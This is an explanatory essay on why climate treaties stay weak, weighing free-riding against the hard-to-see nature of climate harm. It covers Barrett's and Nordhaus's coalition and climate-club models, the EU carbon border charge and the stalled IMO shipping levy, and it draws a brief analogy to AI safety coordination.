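# Why climate treaties are weak: free-riding, hard-to-see harm, and which of them applies to AI safety

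## Weak climate treaties and two explanations for them

In climate treaties, states agree to limit their emissions of the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, chiefly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. Almost every state has joined at least one since 1992, yet global emissions have kept growing for most of that time. One of the two main explanations is that each country pays the full cost of its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so each prefers to let others pay. The other is that the harm is so spread out, delayed and disputed that too few people press their governments to act. If the first is right, negotiators should look to penalties, trade measures and cheaper technology, but if the second is right, better evidence of the harm might be enough.

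Which explanation is right also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers and the states that host them give something up to make a system safer, and much of the benefit goes to others, as with cutting emissions. Anyone who takes the climate treaties as a warning for AI needs to know why those treaties are weak.

### What the three treaties require

States adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth summit a month later. Every nation eventually signed it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Parties must report their emissions and adopt measures to limit them, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO (*EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de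 la ONU en febrero de 2027*), but the convention sets no binding emissions target for any country.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialised states to individual emissions targets that together came to about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for developing countries, including China and India. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Little of the protocol still operates, and in November 2026 governments agreed to move its Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries prepare for climate impacts, to the Paris Agreement.

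The Paris Agreement of 2015 reversed this method by letting each country write its own pledge, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution. The parties share a goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years, and each must go further than the one before, as The Tribune noted in *Drastic emission cuts can help return to 1.5°C warming by 2100* (2026). The treaty legally requires countries to submit a pledge and pursue measures towards it, but it does not require them to meet the target they set, and there is no penalty for missing it.

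### Three measures of weakness

A treaty can be weak in who takes part, in how deep the promised cuts are, or in whether countries keep their promises. It can succeed on one of these by failing on another. For example, if a treaty requires no cuts, every country will join and comply.

The climate treaties look strong on participation. The convention has 198 parties, and no state had moved to leave it until the United States did in 2026. But the United States is the second-largest emitter, after China, and accounts for nearly a quarter of all historic carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Associated Press in *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

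The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first exit took effect on 4 November 2020 and ended when the country rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The country gave notice of the second on 27 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations depositary notice *United States of America* (2025). On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 convention, according to the World Resources Institute in WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The formal withdrawal from the convention is dated 27 February 2026 and takes legal effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026), so in December 2026 the United States is still a party to the convention.

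Neither treaty is difficult to leave. After three years as a member, a party can withdraw by giving written notice and waiting one year. Rejoining may be harder for the US. The Senate ratified the convention unanimously in 1992, and the Associated Press notes that Presidents Obama and Biden relied on that vote to enter Paris without asking the Senate again. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a later president who wants to return will have to rejoin the convention first.

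The treaties fall short most plainly in depth. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have pledged with what the Paris temperature goals would need. Its report of 21 October 2026, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The margin of error is plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes, so the tiny fall from 2024 is not yet meaningful. UNEP also dropped the older goal of staying within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit and measured the pledges against the lowest overshoot it still considers possible.

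| | Emissions cut by 2030, from 2025 | Emissions cut by 2035, from 2025 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% | peak of 1.9°C |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | peak of 1.7–1.8°C, about an even chance of 1.5°C by 2100 |

Even if every government fulfilled all its pledges, including those conditional on money or other support from others, emissions in 2035 would exceed the 2°C path by 6 billion tonnes and the 1.5°C path by 16 billion. The five-year cycle of pledges was meant to close this gap, but so far it has not. About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, and those submitted during the past year made a negligible difference to the projections, according to IIASA, an Austrian research institute that contributed to the UNEP report, in *New UN report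 lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

The outlook is worse than it was a year earlier, when UNEP expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries fulfilled their pledges (PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, 2025). Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributed the change to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions (NDTV, *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*). Governments did not generally weaken their pledges during that year.

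Governments' annual climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late, without the consensus needed to adopt its main political text, the Antalya Pact. Mail & Guardian, in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), traced the failure to a dispute over whether to reaffirm the commitment governments had made at COP28 in Dubai to move away from fossil fuels. The last draft left fossil fuels out and kept its references to carbon capture, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a rather different account in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the European Union had then raised objections over trade.

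Delegates did settle 36 other agenda items, but not the mitigation work programme, the talks on cutting emissions. Those talks ended with no decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank whose statement Down To Earth carried in *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The lost pact would have been a political declaration, and every country's pledge stands as it did before. Its failure is therefore better evidence of how little the parties agree on than of any further weakening in the treaties.

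Whether countries keep their promises is the hardest of the three to judge. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges. The gap in emissions between policies and pledges appears to have narrowed since the previous report, but mostly because UNEP changed its calculations after the United States withdrew. It removed the American pledge, made under President Biden, to cut emissions by 61% to 66% by 2035, and used a projection from current American policies instead. Without that change there was little overall progress, as Mail & Guardian reported in *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Because a country's unmet pledge is no longer counted once the country leaves, a compliance rate means little unless participation is considered too.

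Emissions are still rising, but more slowly. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. The slowdown began around the time of the Paris Agreement, but solar and wind power also spread faster in those years than even the most optimistic forecasts had predicted, so the timing alone does not show that the treaty caused it.

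### Free-riding and legibility of harm

A public good is something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A stable climate is a nearly pure example, since nobody can exclude a country from it. Abatement means cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be. A country that abates bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, its *own benefit*, and its decisions depend on how large its government perceives that part to be. Free-riding is leaving others to pay for a public good that one wants and will enjoy anyway. A government that sees no value in a stable climate and does nothing is therefore not free-riding.

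The other explanation concerns the legibility of harm, which is how easily people can see a harm, trace it to its cause and agree on its size. A harm can be legible in one of these ways but not the others. Everyone in a city can see its smog, but nobody may know which of a thousand chimneys and exhaust pipes to blame. A radiation leak is invisible, but instruments can trace it to a single plant. People can also see a harm and know its source, yet differ tenfold over how much damage it will do.

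Climate change does poorly on all three. Carbon dioxide has no colour or smell, and because it stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, much of the damage comes long after the emission. It also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a flood in one country can't be traced to a particular power station. People also disagree about the size of the harm. Scientists have warned of irreversible change, while an American president has called climate change a hoax.

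Each of these gaps reduces the benefit a government thinks it would get from abatement. If people cannot see a harm, their government assigns no value to avoiding it. If they see the harm but cannot trace it to its cause, the government may regret the damage without believing that abatement would reduce it. If the size of the harm is disputed, a government that dislikes the cost of abatement can choose the lowest estimate.

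### An example with ten countries

An invented example shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose ten identical countries can each choose whether to abate. Abating costs a country 5 and gives every country, including the one that abates, a benefit that its government perceives as *b*. One act of abatement is therefore worth 10*b* to the group but only *b* to the country that abates. The outcome depends on whether 5 is less than *b*, between *b* and 10*b*, or more than 10*b*.

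| Perceived benefit *b* | Each country's net gain if all ten abate | Net gain from abating alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (range: below 0.5) | 10 × 0.4 − 5 = −1 | 0.4 − 5 = −4.6 | Nobody wants a treaty |
| 2 (range: 0.5 to 5) | 10 × 2 − 5 = 15 | 2 − 5 = −3 | All want abatement, each leaves it to others |
| 6 (range: above 5) | 10 × 6 − 5 = 55 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Each abates without a treaty |

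When *b* is 0.4, even joint action looks like a loss to each country, because ten acts of abatement bring it 4 and its own share costs 5. The treaty fails because no country thinks the result is worth the price, not because any country hopes to free-ride on the others.

When *b* is 2, the governments would gain a lot if they all abated, but none of them does. If the other nine countries abate, a country ends with 15 by joining them and 18 by staying out, because it benefits from their abatement at no cost to itself. If the others do nothing, it loses 3 by abating alone. Whatever the others do, its own abatement brings it 2 and costs it 5, so no country abates and all ten end with zero instead of 15. A treaty would be worth having here if something could keep countries in it. Researchers use models of treaty membership to study that problem.

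Once *b* reaches 6, a country gains by abating even if no other does. A treaty may then be easy to sign and set high targets, but it adds little to what its members would have done anyway. With *n* countries and a cost of *c*, free-riding occurs when *b* is between *c*/*n* and *c*, so for a given cost this range widens as the number of countries rises.

Clearer harm raises the perceived *b*, and cheaper technology lowers the cost. Either can move countries from one range to another, but not necessarily far enough for them to abate. Suppose that better science raises *b* from 0.4 to 2 while the cost stays at 5. Governments that had no interest in a treaty now want one badly, but still none of them abates. Emissions stay the same, although the reason has changed from lack of interest to free-riding. Evidence alone would end the free-riding only if it raised *b* above 5. Cheaper technology could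 also end it. With *b* at 2, a fall in the cost from 5 to 1 is enough for each country to act alone. With *b* at 0.4, the cost would have to fall below 0.4.

Real countries differ, so a low-lying island and an oil exporter may fall in different ranges in the same year. The example also treats each country as a single actor with one cost and one benefit, but within a country some people gain from abatement and others lose. A third explanation, based on domestic politics, starts from that objection.

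### The question as two counterfactuals

Countries fail to cut emissions in both of the lower ranges, so the weakness of climate treaties alone can't show which explanation is right. Asking what would have happened if only one thing had been different helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that since 1990 everyone had been able to see the harm from emissions, trace it and agree on its size, and that cutting emissions had cost the same as it actually did. If states would then have made a strong treaty, the main obstacle was that the harm was hard to see. If they would not have, governments would have waited for one another to act even though they knew what they were losing, as the free-riding explanation predicts.

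In the reverse case, the harm would have stayed as unclear as it was, but cuts would have been cheap. If a strong treaty had followed, that would mean states can stop causing a harm they barely understand if stopping costs them little. Clear evidence would then look less necessary, but the legibility explanation would not be refuted outright, since a low enough cost gets countries past both boundaries in the example. If no strong treaty had followed, that would count heavily in favour of the legibility explanation, because governments would have refused to pay even a small price for a benefit they could not make out.

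Nobody can rerun the years since 1990, but some other treaties come close to one experiment or the other. In some cases people saw the harm clearly while the remedy stayed expensive, and in others a cheap remedy arrived while the harm was still in dispute.

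## The free-rider explanation and the treaties it predicts

The free-rider explanation applies even if every government knows how much warming will harm its country and wants the others to cut emissions. The economists Scott Barrett and William Nordhaus have each argued that a treaty among many countries will still either attract few members or require little of them, unless countries that stay out face a penalty. No higher authority can compel a state to join a treaty or remain in one, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member prefers staying in to leaving.

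### Why the stable treaty has three members

In the earlier example, each of ten countries either abated or did nothing. The standard model lets a country choose how much to abate. Call one country's abatement *q* and the total for all countries *Q*. Every country gains *b* from each unit of *Q*, whoever supplies it, and pays (*c*/2)*q*² for its own abatement, so its payoff is

*bQ* − (*c*/2)*q*²

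Because the cost rises with the square of *q*, each further unit costs more than the one before, and the next small unit costs *cq* per unit. A country acting alone abates until that cost equals its own benefit of *b*, so it abates *b*/*c*. Members of a coalition of *k* countries count the benefit to all members, *kb* per unit, so each abates *kb*/*c*. Countries outside the coalition still abate *b*/*c*.

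In the model, each government first chooses whether to join the treaty. Members then set their abatement jointly, while each outsider sets its own. Economists borrowed this set-up from research on cartels, as Kolstad (2014) explains in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

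When a country leaves a coalition of *k* members, its own abatement drops from *kb*/*c* to *b*/*c*. Each of the *k* − 1 remaining members also abates *b*/*c* less, because it has one fewer partner to consider. Total abatement therefore falls by 2(*k* − 1)*b*/*c*. The departing country loses a benefit of 2(*k* − 1)*b*²/*c* but saves (*k*² − 1)*b*²/(2*c*) on abatement. Since *k*² − 1 equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1), the loss is at least as large as the saving only if *k* + 1 is no more than 4, so a stable coalition can have at most three members. This limit does not depend on *b*, *c* or the number of countries in the world.

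With ten countries and *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the figures are as follows.

| Treaty members | Abatement by each member | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country abates 1 and gets a net benefit of 9.5. Under full cooperation, each gets 50. But if one country leaves the full treaty, the other nine still abate 9 each and the country that left abates 1, for a total of 82. After subtracting the 0.5 cost of its own abatement, the country that left gets 81.5. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the treaty shrinks until no member gains by leaving.

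A treaty with three members is stable. Each member ends with 11.5, while each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5. No outsider joins because it would then get only 14, and a member that left would still get 11.5. Because of this tie, a treaty with two members is also stable. Nordhaus reached the same result and uses the lower number.

The stable treaty adds 6 of the 90 units of abatement that full cooperation would add. This share shrinks as the number of countries grows. With a hundred such countries, total abatement would be 100 without a treaty, 106 with the stable treaty and 10,000 with full cooperation.

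### Large treaties and small gains

Other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce larger treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can improve little on what they would do alone. According to Kolstad, Barrett could not solve the general case algebraically, so he used simulations. In most of them, a treaty kept many members only when cooperation would gain them little.

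The earlier all-or-nothing example shows why. Abating cost a country 5 and brought each of the ten countries 2. Three countries that abate together get 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 each. If one leaves, the other two would each get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 if they continued, so they stop, and all three get nothing. Knowing this, all three stay. A fourth member could leave without the others stopping, because the remaining three would still gain from abating.

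If the benefit falls from 2 to 0.51, it takes all ten countries to cover the cost of 5. A single departure would end the treaty, so all ten stay, and each gains 0.1. When the benefit was 2, full cooperation would have gained each country 15, but only three countries would have stayed in the treaty.

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved a general version of this. For some problems, even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation. For others, 200 countries can sustain it, but only if the total gains are small, or in his words "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

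Game theorists have shown that the threat of punishment can sustain full cooperation among any number of players if they meet repeatedly, as governments do, and care enough about the future. Barrett replied that governments must also be willing to carry out the threat. To punish a country that stops abating, the others must stop too, which hurts them as well. The more of them there are, the more they lose, until they would rather negotiate a new deal than punish anyone.

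Later theorists were less pessimistic. Kolstad cites work by Asheim and Holtsmark in which countries sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough and the treaty includes punishments that members have no reason to renegotiate. The limit on membership therefore depends partly on how patient governments are. The one-time model, which predicts small treaties, better describes governments that look only a few years ahead.

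Kolstad added governments' concern for one another's welfare to the model and found that it made countries willing to abate in more situations but made the stable treaty smaller. Fewer members are then enough to make abatement worthwhile. A large group can therefore lose a member and keep abating, so the fear of collapse no longer keeps countries in.

### Joining a treaty and complying with it

States nearly always comply with the environmental treaties they join. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as evidence that treaties rarely need sanctions, because states feel bound by international norms. George Downs and colleagues answered that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that would require much of them.

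Barrett thought that both sides had confused the problem of keeping countries in a treaty with the problem of making them comply with it. He pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a country has to comply only with a treaty it belongs to, and that it can leave by giving notice. The worst a member can do by cheating is to abate as little as it would outside the treaty, so a punishment severe and credible enough to stop it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. But preventing cheating is not enough to keep countries in. The ten-country model assumes that every member keeps its promises perfectly, and the stable treaty still has only three members.

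The American exits from the Paris Agreement illustrate the point. Even if the agreement had imposed a heavy fine for missing a pledge, the United States could have avoided it by withdrawing with a year's notice.

Free-riding can also occur when every country joins. Barrett argues that if governments negotiate by consensus, they may all sign but promise too little, because larger promises would have to be enforced by punishments that nobody believes in. Such a treaty can still be better than a small, demanding one. If the ten countries in the table each agreed to abate 2, total abatement would be 20, more than the 16 from the stable treaty, and each country would have a net benefit of 18. If the others kept their targets unchanged, a country would gain only 0.5 by leaving this treaty, compared with 40.5 by leaving full cooperation, so a mild punishment could be enough to deter it.

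The 1992 climate convention, with its near-universal membership and no binding targets, fits this argument, though it does not rule out the legibility explanation.

### The carbon price a country sets alone

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) turns the argument into a rule about carbon prices. A carbon price is what an emitter pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or by buying a permit. Under the rule, a country acting alone sets its price at the damage a tonne does worldwide multiplied by the country's share of that damage. Nordhaus assumes that this share is proportional to the size of the country's economy. If a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy bears $2.50 of it and charges its own emitters $2.50, while the other $22.50 of damage falls on other countries.

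Under this rule, each country's carbon price is its share of the world economy times the global damage. Each price is weighted by that same share in the world average, so the average, as a fraction of the efficient price, is the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries this is 10%, the same as the ratio of the 10 units of abatement without a treaty to the 100 units with full cooperation. For the world's actual economies, Nordhaus calculates about 12%, and an earlier, more detailed model of his gave 11%. The rule also implies that large economies should price carbon higher than small ones, which researchers can check against the record.

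These are the damages that governments perceive, and Nordhaus notes that their estimates may be wrong. If every government came to believe the harm was four times as large, each would raise its own carbon price fourfold. The efficient price would rise fourfold too, so countries acting alone would still reach only about 12% of it. In this model, clearer evidence of harm would increase abatement but not reduce the incentive to free-ride.

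He adds that the present generation free-rides on later ones. It pays for abatement now, and most of the benefit comes after its time.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A climate club is a group of countries with a common climate policy that penalises trade from countries outside it. In Nordhaus's version, every member agrees to a minimum carbon price and charges a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make outsiders join by reducing what they gain from staying out. Because the penalty is on trade, members can punish outsiders while continuing to cut their own emissions.

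Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%, to get 44 versions of the club. For each version, a computer searched for a set of members that no group of countries could profitably change by joining or leaving together. He also used 2011 data to work through the United States' decision whether to join at a carbon price of $25, assuming all other high-income countries had joined.

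| Billions of dollars a year | Cost of abatement | Damage avoided | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stays out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Joins, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stays out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States does better outside the treaty by $8.2 billion a year if members charge outsiders no tariff, but better inside by $44.1 billion a year if they charge 4%. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Avoiding those tariffs itself is worth less than half as much.

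Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. When there was a tariff, participation depended heavily on how much abatement the club required.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all 15 regions join | Regions that joined |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a tariff of 1%, all at slightly higher rates |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at a tariff of 2%, 13 at 6% |
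| $100 | 72% | About 4 at a tariff of 9%, never all 15 |

A club with a carbon price of $100 a tonne fails because the cost of membership rises with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not. In every version, Nordhaus set the club's price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon. A country that bears a tenth of that damage has to raise its own price from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club. Abatement costs climb steeply over the second range. In these simulations, greater harm made cooperation more valuable but also harder to enforce. Nordhaus concluded that very deep cuts would need cheaper technology as well as tariffs.

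Regions with low carbon intensity (few emissions per unit of output) joined most often. The European Union joined in 83% of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%.

Nordhaus also ran simulations without tariffs, starting with the industrialised countries that had targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Every run ended with countries abating only as much as they would alone, and he inferred that Kyoto had been doomed from the start. That inference depends on the model's assumption that governments consider only their own national welfare, so the simulations are not independent evidence that the assumption is true.

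The model covers a single period, so it cannot show whether a club would survive as its carbon price rose over decades. Nordhaus left that question to later research, saying it would need a model with several periods. He also assumed that outsiders never retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to permit the tariffs.

### The European Union's carbon border charge

No group of countries has adopted Nordhaus's uniform tariff, but the European Union now charges importers for carbon. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. European producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and the charge imposes a similar cost on foreign producers who sell there.

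Importers pay by buying certificates, one for each tonne of emissions from making the goods. The price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 (Crowell & Moring, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026). An importer needs fewer certificates if European producers of the same goods receive free permits, or if the foreign producer has already paid a carbon price elsewhere. Anyone who hands in too few pays a penalty of €100 a tonne. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand in those they owe for 2026 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). Importers already incur the charge, but none has yet bought a certificate, so it is too early to judge how the charge affects other governments.

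The effect may well be small. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the charge as a tool to promote decarbonisation worldwide and to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when production moves to countries with looser climate rules. Preventing leakage protects Europe's emissions cuts, but it does not require other countries to join a treaty. Nordhaus rejected this kind of charge for his club because it covers only the carbon in traded goods. His example was American coal-fired power, a major source of emissions. The United States exported less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge on it would have made almost no difference.

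Estimates for China support him. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that the charge on Chinese goods will be €1.385 billion a year in 2034, when it is fully phased in, if exports are as carbon-intensive as the Chinese average. The steel exports covered by the charge are only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. If Chinese firms sent their lowest-carbon products to Europe, the charge would fall to €303 million, and higher European prices would leave them with a net gain of €147 million. They could do this partly through resource shuffling, which means sending Europe the clean steel they already make and selling the rest elsewhere, without necessarily changing China's total emissions.

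The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a clearer incentive to price carbon, because a government that does so keeps money its exporters would otherwise pay to Europe. However, Neder expects the deduction to be very small for China, because Chinese firms receive many of their permits free.

On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to widen the charge. From 2028 it will also apply to 417 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, raising the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The deal also gives the European Commission stronger powers against resource shuffling. Both institutions must still formally adopt the deal (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border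 levy*).

The same deal allows temporary exemptions if unforeseen events severely harm the European market or if prices keep rising. Parliament had opposed these exemptions and wanted to use revenue from the charge to help the industries it hurt, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026). Foreign exporters now know that Europe may suspend the charge when it becomes expensive for Europeans.

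### The shipping framework and American pressure

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, came close to adopting the first worldwide charge on greenhouse gases. Its draft Net-Zero Framework would gradually tighten a limit on emissions from marine fuel and charge ships for what they emit above it. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Shipping accounts for nearly 3% of global emissions.

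In April 2025, 63 states supported the draft. Before the October meeting that was to adopt it, the United States threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to myMotherLode's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). In the latest vote on the framework, on 17 October 2025, member states voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

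The United States then asked the IMO in March 2026 to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). After talks in September, observers thought that at least two thirds of states still favoured a central system for pricing emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But five more days of negotiation in November did not resolve the main disputes, and delegates did not hold the session planned for 4 December 2026 to adopt the rules. Talks will continue in 2027, and the rules would take effect 16 months after adoption.

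In Nordhaus's model, members of a club use trade penalties to get outsiders to join. At the IMO, the most powerful opponent of a carbon charge threatened such penalties to keep other countries from adopting one. Trade penalties can work for or against an agreement, depending on which side has the larger market and is willing to use it as leverage.

The number of votes the threats changed is uncertain. Many states that had not declared a position voted for the delay, as one would expect if they feared American penalties. But Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the charge, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. A narrow majority might not have been enough anyway, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. Liberia, where many ships are registered,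 opposed the framework. So did Panama in 2026, according to an observer for a German conservation group quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

The United States wanted nobody to adopt the charge, so its position was not free-riding in the strict sense. German shipowners behaved more as the theory predicts. According to cash.ch, they supported the framework because the European Union and Britain already have similar rules that their foreign competitors escape. They wanted everyone else to pay as well, since they had to pay anyway.

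### Retaliation, trade law and the credibility of tariffs

Nordhaus's results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate against the club's tariffs. In his example, the United States would be better off inside the club by $44.1 billion a year, or by $7.4 billion if it gained nothing from charging tariffs on outsiders. Retaliation that cost it more than that would make staying out the better choice. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that countries would see tariffs in support of an unfair treaty as illegitimate and might respond with a trade war.

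Nordhaus proposed amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He preferred this to stretching the existing rules, under which the way a country produces some of its goods cannot justify a uniform tariff on all of them. But countries would have to agree to the amendments, including those that expect to pay the tariffs. Nordhaus thought they might, since every region in his model did better under a club with modest carbon prices than with no cooperation. Even South Africa, the region least favorable to carbon pricing, did better with a worldwide price of $18 than with the $3 that would prevail without an agreement. This argument can persuade only governments that perceive the damage his model assigns to them.

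The European charge raises a milder form of the legal problem because importers pay according to the emissions from making their goods. Barrett doubted that officials could calculate those emissions for every traded product. The European Union has avoided most of that difficulty by covering a limited list of goods and letting importers use standard values where they lack data, but the charge therefore misses most of a country's emissions. Barrett also noted, around 2000, that the ozone treaty's trade measures appeared to conflict with trade rules and that no country had complained. Governments may tolerate a legally doubtful penalty if they accept its purpose.

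The threat of a tariff also has to be credible. Punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett argues that more severe punishments are less credible. Nordhaus replied that small tariffs are an exception, because they push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. In his model, an extra American tariff of 1% on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%. A country would then want to carry out the threat, provided that the tariff stayed small and the other side did not respond. European legislators seem less sure that their own charge is painless, since they included exemptions for rising prices.

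Credible trade threats have worked before. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President Bush removed the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. As Barrett points out, a threat that works never has to be carried out, so one cannot judge a penalty by how often governments use it.

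But a steel dispute is easier to settle than a climate dispute. The European Union was defending its own exporters and could aim its tariffs at the one country that had harmed them. A country that punishes a climate free-rider strains its own diplomatic relations, while the whole world shares the benefit of the extra abatement. Each government may therefore free-ride again by leaving the punishing to others. Nordhaus's tariff avoids this only as long as the countries that impose it gain from doing so.

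Barrett also thought it unfair to penalise a country merely for staying out. He argued that threats against countries that damage the climate but have little interest in protecting it often need to come with compensation. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rose. Neither proposal addresses a rich country whose government sees no value in a stable climate. Tariffs might make it cut emissions, but it would be giving in to pressure rather than contributing its share to something it wanted.

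## The explanation from diffuse and disputed harm

According to the legibility explanation, some governments see little value in a stable climate because their voters are not worried enough about climate change, even though almost all climate scientists warn of serious harm. Politicians make costly commitments when worried voters press them to. People worry most about dangers they have felt or can picture, and climate change is hard to feel or picture.

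### From damage to a treaty commitment

| Step | What has to happen | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| From damage to experience | People notice the harm in their own lives | Much of the damage comes decades after the emission, as a shift in averages and odds |
| From experience to concern | They connect the harm to emissions and fear more of it | Floods and storms also happened before, and millions of emitters share the blame |
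| From concern to pressure | They vote, protest or lobby | Many of the worst-affected people live abroad or are not yet born |
| From pressure to commitment | Their government promises costly cuts | Opponents dispute the harm, and a weak promise may satisfy voters |

Losses at each step multiply. In the earlier example with ten countries, abating cost 5, and a country would abate alone if it perceived a benefit above 5. Suppose the true benefit is 6, but the perceived benefit halves at each of the four steps. The government then acts as if the benefit were 6 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.4. At that level, even joint action doesn't look worthwhile, so no country wants a treaty, although each would gain by abating alone.

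Nobody can measure the real fractions, but the example shows that a government can end up indifferent even if people aren't wholly ignorant at any step.

### Learning from experience and from statistics

The best-known account of why people worry so little about climate change is psychologist Elke Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Weber argued that people protect themselves when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do.

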